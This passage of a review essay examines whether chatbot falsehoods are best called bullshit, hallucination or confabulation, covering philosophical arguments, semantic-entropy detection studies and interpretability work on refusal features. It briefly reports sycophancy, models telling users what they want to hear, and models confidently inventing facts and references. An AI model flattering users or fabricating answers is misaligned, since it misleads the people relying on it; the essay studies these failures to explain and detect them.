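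### Does indifference follow from predicting text?

People who say that chatbots are indifferent to truth most often argue that chatbots produce likely sentences, which need not be true. The political theorist Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, answers this argument by comparing a chatbot to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps a walker find geographic north because magnetic north lies in roughly the same direction. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. Routledge concludes that a model can track truth indirectly, and that how well it does depends on its training data and post-training.

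One reader objected in the comments that a compass points to the magnetic pole and becomes erratic near the geographic one, and added that this made the compass a very good analogy. The analogy fits because probability is a good guide to truth where many people have written accurately about something, but a bad one where nobody has.

Hicks and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They grant that true sentences will be more likely than false ones if people are right more often than chance, but answer that a human bullshitter can also be right more often than chance. Good bullshit usually contains some truth, which helps make it convincing.

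One way to make the disagreement more precise is to ask whether an answer would have been different if the fact had been different. If Einstein had been born a day later, encyclopedias would give 15 March, and so would the chatbot. But the soil chemist could have been born on almost any day in the 1950s without changing the chatbot's answer. When a chatbot repeats a popular myth, its answer depends on what people have written and not on the fact.

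A bluffing student would pass this test for anything he happened to remember, so passing it does not show that a speaker cares about truth. It does show that the answer carries information about the world, which is what someone relying on a date needs, whether or not the speaker cares. Next-token prediction therefore does not make every answer insensitive to the facts, though it allows a chatbot to produce an answer even when it has no relevant information.

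### Does it follow from having no beliefs?

Hicks and colleagues argue that if ChatGPT has no attitudes at all, it has none towards the truth, and they count this as indifference. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, the philosopher Fisher (2024) accepts this for the sake of argument but objects that their definition of bullshit applies only to speakers. Philosophers normally hold that someone has said something only if they had the right kind of intention. Pebbles on a beach that happen to spell "hi", for example, have not greeted anyone. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it is not a speaker either, so it says nothing whose truth it could be indifferent to.

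*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature community site, makes a similar objection more bluntly. It says that calling a model indifferent is a category mistake, like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output.

One could reply that this is a dispute about the word "speaker". The chatbot's sentence about the soil chemist is in English and answers her former colleague's question, and he may act on it. Fisher agrees that the output plays the role a person's answer would, and she bases her own definition on this.

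A larger problem is that the argument from having no beliefs also applies to pocket calculators. A calculator has no beliefs, and it displays results that look like claims. By the same reasoning, it would be indifferent to the truth of "12 × 12 = 144", however accurate it became. The charge fails for calculators because their makers designed them to give right answers. Whether it holds for ChatGPT therefore depends on whether its makers designed it to do the same, and its lack of beliefs matters little.

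### Does it survive post-training and search?

The claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be convincing rather than accurate describes pretraining better than it describes the product people use. In post-training, developers reward correct answers, among other things. Gunkel and Coghlan raised this objection in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2025. According to Wyatt (2026), in *Output first*, a conference talk on the dispute, they agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit but point out that models tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading.

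Hicks and colleagues say little about this in their 2024 paper. They describe training as prediction, with feedback on whether the prediction was right. They mention OpenAI's plan to train models to reason step by step, but doubted that it would completely solve the problem of accuracy or that the result would still be a large language model rather than some broader form of AI. The second doubt is a large concession, because chatbots that work through a problem in steps before answering are now common, and by the paper's own standards its argument may not cover them.

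Post-training does not automatically produce accuracy, however. If the people who rate answers prefer agreeable ones, the model will learn to be agreeable. Fisher mentions the charge of "sycophancy", that a model tells users what they want to hear even when the evidence conflicts with it. The claim that a chatbot is indifferent to truth thus becomes a claim about what its developers rewarded, and could be true of some products but not others.

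The disagreement is sharper over search, because both sides discuss the same tool and cite the same tests of it. Wolfram Alpha is a program that computes answers from stored data and formal rules, and OpenAI let ChatGPT send questions to it. In 2023 Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson tested the combination on mathematics and science problems and found that the model often failed to put a problem into a form that Wolfram Alpha could use. Hicks and colleagues think this should be expected, because the model writes a query the way it writes everything else, by producing something that looks like one. In their view, it then uses the result to make its answer more convincing, not to pass on the information. They conclude that connecting a model to a database does not solve the problem.

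Fisher concedes that ChatGPT's connection to Wolfram Alpha often fails. But she thinks ChatGPT is not bullshitting when it does get an answer from Wolfram Alpha, such as the distance between two cities, and passes it on.

Her argument is stronger, because the failures are evidence of inaccuracy, which is different from indifference to truth. Someone who looks up a date in a bad encyclopedia and repeats it has made an honest error. If the chatbot finds a page about someone else with the soil chemist's name and reports that person's date of birth, the answer is wrong but still based on a source. Hicks and colleagues would still be right about a chatbot that first wrote a date and then added a citation for show.

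### Fisher's "mindless bullshitting"

Fisher doubts that a chatbot can have attitudes, so she defines bullshitting by how a system produces its answer rather than by its attitude. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a request for facts with a claim "without having assessed that content for truth or falsity". Requests for fiction do not count, because the user does not want reliable information. A language model that merely predicts the next word therefore bullshits whenever it answers a factual question, and Fisher regards this as its default. She accepts much of what Hicks and colleagues say about such a model, but she rejects the idea that language models bullshit by nature, because a developer can add a step that checks whether claims are true.

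The system could run the check after writing an answer but before showing it, comparing the answer with existing sources and then removing it or marking it as doubtful. It could also run the check earlier, by recognising a factual question and either handing it to a search engine or warning the user not to rely on a chatbot for facts. Neither approach requires the answer to be true or the source to be good. Fisher even imagines a system that checks its claims and releases only the false ones, which would be closer to lying than to bullshitting.

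Her own evidence that chatbots can stop is slight. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, an event she had never heard of. It described a garden party in the summer of 1992, with photographers present and Major emerging soaked but smiling. In November she gave it the same prompt, and it replied that it knew of no such incident. She thought ChatGPT might have begun to check its answers, but reports that other users were still getting false accounts.

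The two replies cannot settle whether a model is indifferent to truth, because a model can learn in post-training to answer odd questions with "there is no record of this" without checking any record. On Fisher's definition, it would still be bullshitting, even though its reply was correct.

The definition also sets a stricter standard for answering from memory than we apply to people. We don't call it bullshit when someone gives Einstein's date of birth from memory without checking it first. If training has fixed the date so firmly that a chatbot hardly ever gives another, it is hard to see why the chatbot should need a separate check. Fisher could answer that the person acquired a belief and the chatbot did not, but she introduced the procedure to avoid such questions.

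These difficulties do not undermine her conclusion that the tendency to bullshit depends on the make-up of the particular model. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"*, an author's post about a paper on the Chinese model DeepSeek, likewise holds that the charge can apply to one system and not another, and that it fits DeepSeek better than ChatGPT.

### Judging the answer instead of the process

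Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on a chatbot. He requires anyone who does so to understand how language models function and what they produce, and to be able to recognise bullshit. His question is partly about tact and usefulness, since a person could believe that chatbots are indifferent to truth and still sometimes think it unwise to say so.

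Gunkel and Coghlan would decide whether to apply the word "bullshit" by looking only at what a model produces, not at how it functions. As Wyatt reports their argument, an output is bullshit because of flaws such as falsity, exaggeration, bad logic, shallowness or false profundity. The word can then distinguish bad answers from good ones again. This approach also avoids comparing a chatbot to a human bullshitter, who could care about the truth but does not. It is highly contentious whether a chatbot can care at all.

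Wyatt contrasts two examples. He asks ChatGPT for five recent articles on a topic in the philosophy of truth, and none of the five exists. He gives Claude a draft of a paper to criticise, and it finds significant flaws that he had missed. On Hicks and colleagues' view, both responses are bullshit, but Wyatt thinks hardly anyone would call Claude's criticism that.

Since Gunkel and Coghlan did not work out a full definition, Wyatt offers one. He takes the idea from the philosopher Florian Cova, who describes a tourist in a French restaurant pointing at random to a line on the menu. The waiter says it is the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence, which turns out to be sardines in oil. The name is not false, and a trained customer might guess the dish from it, but it makes the dish sound much grander than it is. In Wyatt's simpler version, a claim that someone offers as a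 contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

This definition fits the five invented articles. But it also fits honest mistakes, such as the clerk's misreading of the soil chemist's file, which Frankfurt meant his concept to exclude. It also has trouble with lucky guesses. If the chatbot had picked 2 November 1958, the answer would have helped the user and so would not be bullshit by this definition, even though the chatbot had no better basis for that date than for 9 June 1961.

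Wyatt defines bullshitting, as distinct from bullshit, as running a process that produces bullshit more often than not. On this view, a chatbot that usually answers well is not bullshitting when it invents a reference, although the invented reference is still bullshit. To show how much depends on the circumstances, he uses the question of when Sally Hemings, an American woman whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born. A model is disposed to produce bullshit in reply if it was trained only on recent medical articles and has learned to answer every question, but not if it was trained on a wide range of texts about early American history and has learned to answer only when it has the information.

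Wyatt does not think Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons are decisive, because a better account of the process might also distinguish good cases from bad ones. Fisher's account already does this to some extent. Describing the process is more useful to a user who wants to know why an answer is bad and whether the next one is likely to be better.

### Does bullshit need a motive?

In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) claims that Fisher, Tigard, and Gunkel and Coghlan address Hicks and colleagues' argument on its own terms only partly or not at all. He argues that the critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. (Some academics call bland machine-written text in student essays "botshit".)

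Routledge's shorter article concentrates on motive. He reads Frankfurt as a moralist who thinks bullshit is dangerous because the bullshitter pursues an ulterior purpose with no regard for the truth, and so weakens the respect for truth that institutions depend on. Routledge argues that indifference to truth without such a purpose is not bullshit. An actor rehearsing a script and someone singing a song do not care whether their words are true, but they are not bullshitting. He thinks that chatbots have no such purpose either. They may have biases, including political ones that come from their owners, but a biased source need not be indifferent to truth.

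The actor is a good counterexample to the 2024 paper's general definition, which covers any utterance. It is less of a problem for a definition like Fisher's, which covers only answers to factual questions, because nobody takes an actor's lines as an answer to a question they have asked. Hicks and colleagues also deny that the danger depends on a motive. They think that a speaker who wants to seem truthful and one who talks for the sake of talking both do the damage Frankfurt feared.

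False output probably does damage whether or not anyone had a reason for producing it, since a false date of birth misleads people either way. But Frankfurt's word "bullshit" is also a rebuke, which makes sense only when aimed at someone who could have done otherwise. The soft version of the term can still serve as a warning about the output, but any rebuke has to be aimed at people.

Routledge also asks what a language model is for, drawing on philosophers who disagree about how a thing gets its function. One of them, Larry Wright, proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. His proposal casts doubt on the claim that ChatGPT's main function is to imitate human speech. Companies keep paying for chatbots partly because the answers are often right, so on Wright's view, giving right answers could be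 part of a chatbot's function, and imitation might be only a means to it.

The rest of the dispute is about education. In 2024 Hicks told Times Higher Education that he hoped the term "bullshit" might dissuade students from using the technology. Routledge thinks this hope is futile and the term counterproductive. He cites a 2025 survey in which 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% the year before. He thinks the term encourages universities to ban the tools or design assessments around them, when they should be teaching students to question the output. But nobody knows what the survey figure would have been without the term, so it cannot establish whether the term had any effect.

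Routledge would prefer more specific critical words. He suggests "botsplaining" for a confident explanation with no basis and "botlicking" for flattery of the user. Both are jokes, but each names a kind of output that someone could learn to spot. "Bullshit" in the Glasgow sense is no help in telling kinds of output apart, because it applies to everything a language model produces.

### Plain words

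The test that Pantsar and Fabry apply to all three metaphors shows the main weakness of "bullshitting". A human bullshitter has an agenda, as when a politician wants votes or a student wants a mark. The closest thing a chatbot has is the target its developers set in training, which can be described without the metaphor. Anyone who also ascribes an intention to the chatbot should be able to say what this adds to the description.

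Pantsar and Fabry therefore call on people who use such metaphors to justify them. The loss from giving up a metaphor, if any, depends on what replaces it.

"Inaccurate" describes only the sentence, and anyone with a reliable source can check whether it applies. But the word doesn't apply to a lucky guess, even though a user who received the soil chemist's correct date by chance ran the same risk as one who received the wrong date.

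"Error" fits a little better, because it implies a standard that the output failed to meet. Hicks and colleagues would object even to this word, since they warn against talking as if chatbots make mistakes in the pursuit of true claims, but a clock can be in error by five minutes without pursuing anything. The main problem with "error" is that, like "wrong", it covers too many kinds of failure to indicate which to expect.

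"Irregularity" is the worst of these replacements because it suggests a departure from normal operation, which is what Bergstrom and Ogbunu disliked about the clinical words.

"Unsupported" would cover some of what these words miss. It applies to any answer, right or wrong, that nothing in the chatbot's sources or training supports, and it implies nothing about a mind. But it is harder to apply than "inaccurate", because a user can look up the soil chemist's date of birth but usually cannot see what the chatbot based its answer on.

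## Tests of output: two definitions of confabulation

A user who cannot see what a chatbot based its answer on can still test the answer by asking again. If the chatbot gives different dates of birth for the same soil chemist, at most one of them is right. Researchers have built a measurement on this idea and, in doing so, have given "confabulation" two technical definitions that classify the same errors differently. Yarin Gal, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, co-wrote both definitions.

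### Wrong and arbitrary

The earlier definition comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, in which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that determines which tokens the program picks when it samples. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is incorrect, although the instructions are identical each time.

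This definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because its training text contained a common misconception. It also excludes "lies" in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning. Farquhar and colleagues think these have different mechanisms even when the symptoms look alike, and that grouping them all under "hallucination" is unhelpful. They treat confabulation as one kind of hallucination, whereas Smith and colleagues had proposed "confabulation" as a replacement for "hallucination".

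### Computing semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures this arbitrariness. To compute it, Farquhar and colleagues first sample ten answers from the same model at a temperature of 1, changing only the random seed. At this temperature, the answers vary roughly as much as the model's probabilities imply. They also sample one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to the model's most probable answer, and mark only this one as right or wrong.

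Next, a language model sorts the ten answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. For example, "2 November 1958" and "She was born on 2 November 1958" go together.

The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The main version of the method calculates p(c) from the probabilities the model gave to the answers in the group. A simpler version uses the group's share of the ten answers. The simpler version performed about as well, and anyone who can ask a chatbot the same question ten times can use it.

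Suppose a chatbot gives the soil chemist's date of birth as 9 June 1961 five times, 2 November 1958 three times and 30 January 1955 twice. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they contribute 0.347, 0.361 and 0.322 to the sum. The semantic entropy is about 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy when natural logarithms are used). If all ten answers give the same date, the single group has a share of 1 and the entropy is 0. Ten different dates would give the maximum for ten answers, about 2.30.

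Without the grouping, ten differently worded statements of Einstein's date of birth would count as ten different answers. But the grouping can fail. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the program put the answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

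### How well semantic entropy finds errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested six openly available models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions because the models made too few errors to study when given them. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' answers with reference answers, and checked its judgements by hand.

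The results are AUROC scores, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790. A method that shows the model its own answers and asks whether the main one is true scored 0.698. Entropy computed on the exact wording scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 0.687.

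These scores measure how well each method predicts wrong answers of any kind, because the researchers had no separate list of confabulations to test against. The wrong answers included consistent errors, which semantic entropy cannot detect, so the researchers regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations were a main kind of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a classifier that could have detected other kinds too. This evidence is indirect, and the models tested are now several generations old.

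They then adapted the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and the researchers found that 45 of the 150 factual claims were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the six questions. This detected false claims better overall than asking GPT-4 whether the claims were true.

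GPT-4 often declined to answer these questions. If more than half of the answers to a question contained a word such as "unknown" or "unclear", the researchers gave the question the maximum uncertainty. This is reasonable for predicting whether a claim is false, but it gives a model that answers "unknown" the same score as one that invents a different answer every time.

In long texts, one error can also make the next harder to detect. If a chatbot wrongly writes that the soil chemist studied in Leeds, it may then consistently name a Leeds professor as her supervisor. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for this pattern in long answers from four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim. This is a single-author preprint, but the effect matters for the biography test,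 where GPT-4 answered each question with access to the text so far.

### Errors that do not vary

Semantic entropy does not help detect an error that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took one answer at the lowest temperature and 15 more at 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance level or worse.

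This result follows almost automatically from the formula. An answer that never changes has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible score, so a correct answer can't look more certain. More surprisingly, the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as the models got larger, while the number of varying errors fell steeply. If that trend continues, confabulation as Farquhar and colleagues define it will make up a shrinking share of errors.

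A test on newer models seems to support this. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank BNY, applied semantic entropy to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on seven sets of questions. Semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62. For between 39% and 99% of the questions on which the model hallucinated, depending on the question set, all ten answers fell into one group.

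However, Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough, instead of checking whether the answers implied each other. This can merge answers that differ only in a number, such as birth years of 1958 and 1985. On a set of financial summaries full of similar names and figures, the ordinary measure scored 0.49, but a version that kept the degrees of similarity scored 0.75. Some of the "identical" answers must therefore have differed in ways the grouping missed, and the 99% figure probably overstates how often GPT-5.4 repeated exactly the same error.

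Variation can also be harmless. One question asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives all four answers has high semantic entropy but has not made anything up.

### Errors that no rewording corrects

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define confabulation by whether anything short of new information can get the model to answer correctly. They take a question that the model has answered wrongly and put it to the model again in many forms. They use up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, several different instructions and five decoding settings, which control how the program picks tokens. With three instructions, that makes 450 combinations. The question then gets one of three labels:

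- **Semantic illusion:** at least one attempt gives the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no attempt gives the right answer, but in at least one the model declines to answer or says that it is unsure.
- **Confabulation:** every attempt gives a wrong answer, and none expresses any uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues count only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations. They exclude answers that express doubt, because the doubt warns readers to check them. They took the name "semantic illusion" from psychologists' work on slips such as the one about Moses and the Ark, and chose "confabulation" because the clinical term suggests a memory that is absent or inaccessible.

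The main experiment used two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which had to answer questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA from memory. At first, all the instructions asked for a bare answer, for instance "Return a concise answer only. No explanation." Confabulations made up 36% of the errors, semantic illusions 62% and expressed uncertainty 2%. The models were then also told to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain. Confabulations fell to 4% of the errors, while expressed uncertainty rose to 32% and semantic illusions to 64%.

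About nine in ten of these confabulations disappeared when the models were allowed to say "I don't know". Part of the drop comes from the labelling rule, under which a question no longer counts as a confabulation if the model says "I don't know" even once, even if all its other answers are confident and wrong. The result still bears on whether "confabulation" is the right word, because a doctor might doubt that diagnosis if a patient, once told he could say "I don't know", said so about most of the things he had been making up.

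### Three cases

The example of the soil chemist's date of birth shows where the two definitions disagree. Each row of the table describes ten answers to the same question. We assume that other wordings of the question produce the same pattern, that the chatbot never expresses uncertainty, and that the answer being judged is 9 June 1961, which is wrong.

| The ten answers | Semantic entropy | Is it "wrong and arbitrary"? | Does every attempt fail? |
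|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June 1961 five times, the correct date three times, another wrong date twice | 1.03 | Yes: confabulation | No: semantic illusion |
| 9 June 1961 five times, a second wrong date three times, a third wrong date twice | 1.03 | Yes: confabulation | Yes: confabulation |
| 9 June 1961 ten times | 0 | No | Yes: confabulation |

When the chatbot's answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, only Farquhar and colleagues call the wrong ones confabulations. Their sotorasib example is of this kind, and it would be a semantic illusion under Kim and colleagues' scheme. When the answers vary but are always wrong, they are confabulations under both definitions. When the chatbot always gives the same wrong date, only Kim and colleagues call it a confabulation.

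Neither definition matches the clinical idea of filling a gap in memory. A model that gives the right date three times in ten has some information about it, so the gap is at most partial. Repeating a popular myth is confabulation under Kim and colleagues' scheme if no wording of the prompt produces the truth, but de Boer and colleagues do not count it as confabulation.

The case in which the model's dates vary and are never right is the closest to the clinical picture. Both definitions count this case as confabulation, but each also counts a kind of error that the other leaves out. Confabulation rates based on different definitions are therefore no more comparable than the hallucination rates in earlier papers.

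### Withholding the answer

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that when semantic entropy is high, developers could have a chatbot decline to answer, warn the user that the answer is unreliable, or search for documents. All three responses make sense when the dates vary, whether or not one of the dates is right. Developers can also measure semantic entropy while the chatbot is in use, because they don't need to know the correct answer. The main drawback is that the system has to generate about ten answers for each one it shows.

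If the chatbot always gives 9 June 1961, semantic entropy is 0 and the system will show the date without a warning. One remedy is to put the question to a different model. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Using a second model's internal signals alongside the first model's improved the detection of repeated errors in all their main comparisons. The low overlap suggests that most of these errors were not popular myths, which both models would probably have repeated, but the overlap may also be low partly because the larger model gets more facts right.

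### Rewording the question

Kim and colleagues recommend that researchers try rewording a question before they add outside knowledge. Few of the papers they audited had done this before concluding that a model needed such knowledge. If some wording produces the right answer, the developers may not need a search engine or further training, but they probably do if no wording works.

To test this, they applied 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations and asked their developers to run the experiments. Some methods intervene while the model is writing, for example by comparing the calculations in its different layers. Others check the finished answer, for example by comparing it with further samples. Three supply or edit knowledge. The methods received only the original question, without the paraphrases or labels.

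Seven of the 14 methods rely on uncertainty estimates. On average, they corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. When the labels accounted for the "I don't know" instruction, the figures were 30.4% and 2.2%. The gap is large compared with the variation between methods, which had a standard deviation of seven or eight percentage points in the first comparison.

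Kim and colleagues defined confabulations as errors that rewording cannot fix, so their result may look circular. They reply that the gap also appears with methods that do no rewording. This is a fair answer but not a complete one, because a question that a model gets wrong in hundreds of attempts is likely to be one of the hardest in the set, and almost any method will do worse on hard questions.

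Rewording is also difficult to use in a real chatbot. The researchers could recognise a semantic illusion because they had the correct answers. If a chatbot gives 9 June 1961 to one wording and 2 November 1958 to another, the two answers alone don't show which date is right. Choosing the most common answer may not help either, because for the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama only 13%.

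Some of those right answers may also have been lucky guesses. Suppose the question is which month the soil chemist was born in, and a chatbot with no information guesses at random for each of 30 paraphrases. The chance of at least one correct guess is 1 − (11/12)³⁰, or about 93%. A correct guess would lead to the label "semantic illusion", which would wrongly suggest that the chatbot had stored the answer. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely, which rules out hints but not luck. Luck matters much less for a full date or an unusual name, because there are many more possible answers.

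### Adding knowledge

Supplying knowledge helped with confabulations only slightly more than anything else did. The three methods that supplied it corrected about 20% of the confabulations they flagged, and they too did better on semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues think success depends on whether the added material contains the missing fact. The three methods also flagged all kinds of error at similar rates, so they often supplied knowledge where a change of wording might have been enough.

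The most capable models may fail to recall facts more often than they lack them, at least for the facts researchers usually test. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has never stored from those it has stored but cannot recall. It tested 13 models and found that leading ones, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% when they answered directly, but only 11–12% when they could first work through the question in writing, which developers call thinking. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

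If a model has stored a fact but cannot recall it, letting it think before answering may solve the problem with fewer resources than a search. Kim and colleagues' instructions asked for short answers, and one explicitly ruled out an explanation, so they could have labelled an error as a confabulation even if thinking would have corrected it. But thinking cannot recover a date that was never in the training text, and the soil chemist's date may well be missing from it.

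### Permission to say "I don't know"

The instruction that allowed the models to say "I don't know" removed far more confabulations than any of the correction methods, but it replaced them with admissions of ignorance rather than right answers. For someone filling in a form, that is still better than a confident wrong date. But the reported shares cover only questions that the model had first answered wrongly, so they do not show how many right answers the same instruction would turn into "I don't know". A developer would need that figure before adding the instruction to a product. How readily a chatbot abstains also depends on what its training rewarded.

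The remaining confabulations were harder to detect. The seven uncertainty-based methods missed 34.2% of confabulations before the labelling included the instruction and 50.4% afterwards. In both conditions, they gave their highest average "hallucination score" to questions labelled as expressed uncertainty (0.61 and 0.57). A detector can therefore appear successful by flagging cases in which the model already expresses doubt, while missing half of the confident errors that show no other sign of being wrong. Among these methods, those that read the model's internal state detected confabulations best.

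### What repeated answers cannot show

Under both definitions, whether an error counts as a confabulation depends on how researchers run the test. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because later wrong answers do not cancel a right one. They therefore treat their confabulation rate as an upper limit on the knowledge a model cannot reach. In their tests, the labels were fairly stable from about ten paraphrases onwards. Semantic entropy similarly depends on the sampling temperature. At 0.5, the temperature Tan and colleagues used, some errors that would vary at 1 will look fixed.

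The tests also give little evidence of whether a model is indifferent to truth. Suppose a careless clerk invents a date of birth for the soil chemist, remembers what he wrote and puts the same date on ten forms. A careful colleague half remembers two dates, cannot decide between them, and writes one on some forms and the other on the rest. Semantic entropy is 0 for the careless clerk's answers and higher for his colleague's. Frankfurt would call only the careless clerk a bullshitter, but nobody could tell that from the dates alone.

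The same is true of belief. Kim and colleagues call an answer confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, so "confident" describes the text, not a state of mind. Farquhar and colleagues go a little further, suggesting that the success of semantic entropy shows that language models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had argued. But varied answers show only that the model's probabilities are spread over several meanings. An observer can use that spread to predict errors even if nothing in the model registers it as doubt.

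## Evidence from inside models: do they register what they do not know?

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can look for a signal that it registered that the soil chemist's date of birth was missing. The chatbot's answers alone cannot settle whether it did. The results researchers should expect depend on which of the competing words is accurate.

A patient who fills a gap in memory has no usable signal that the memory is missing. If "confabulation" is the right word for a chatbot's false output, the chatbot should have no such signal either. An indifferent speaker may have the signal but disregard it, like a student who knows he is bluffing in an exam. A liar goes against the signal by saying what he thinks is false.

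Finding an internal signal of what a model does not know would count against "confabulation". "Bullshit" could still apply if no such signal were found, because a person can be indifferent to truth even if he never notices what he doesn't know.

### Probing and causal intervention

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To probe a model, researchers record the activations for many examples and label each example, for instance by whether the model's answer was right. They train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier can also predict the labels of new examples, the activations contain information correlated with the label.

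However, this information may have no effect on the model's output. A probe may also detect something other than what its designers intended. If a chatbot is usually right about famous people, a probe for right answers might only be detecting fame. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models answer questions in conversation, adds that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode.

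In a causal intervention, researchers change some of the activations while the model is running and observe the output. If strengthening a pattern associated with unfamiliar names makes the chatbot decline to answer, the pattern can affect what the chatbot does. Probing alone cannot show this. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) argues that establishing cause rather than correlation requires an intervention, not another measurement of the same activations.

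### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used both methods on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They had the model complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

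They then analysed the activations with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many patterns, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. Some latents were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One latent responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The best latents worked across players, films, cities and songs.

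The researchers then changed these latents in the chat version of the smaller model, which has 2 billion parameters, and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name latent, the model declined to answer nearly all of them. When they altered its weights so that no part of it could produce that pattern, it declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it changed the answer in one example that closely resembles the case of the soil chemist. When asked when a non-existent player called Wilson Brown was born, the unaltered model replied that it had no access to such details. With the known-name latent strengthened, it said he was born on August 1, 1994.

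The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues found the latents in the base model, before the post-training that teaches a chatbot to decline questions, so they suggest that post-training used an existing mechanism. But the model was poor at reporting what it recognised. When asked whether it was sure it knew a particular name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

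In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features" that are easier to interpret than the original's units. They used the copy to work out which features contributed to an answer, then tested their conclusions by changing those features in the real model.

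When researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. When they instead gave it an unfinished sentence without the chat format, it completed the sentence with "Pickleball". The chat format appears to activate a group of "can't answer" features by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress that default and allow an answer. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport.

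The same mechanism can produce a false answer without any intervention by researchers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, although Haiku did not have the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It declined without intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study.

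Haiku's default refusal looks like a crude version of the inner editor that, according to de Boer and colleagues, confabulating patients have lost. Post-training added this refusal, which depends on whether a name is familiar, only a rough guide to whether the model has the fact. The refusal also complicates Bergstrom and Ogbunu's objection that nothing malfunctions when a chatbot makes something up. One would expect "Pickleball" from a program that continues text plausibly, but Anthropic trained the chat version to avoid such guesses, and in Karpathy's case the safeguard failed.

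These examples show that the mechanism exists in one small model from 2024, but not how many false answers it explains. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from those successes.

### Whether models normally use the signal

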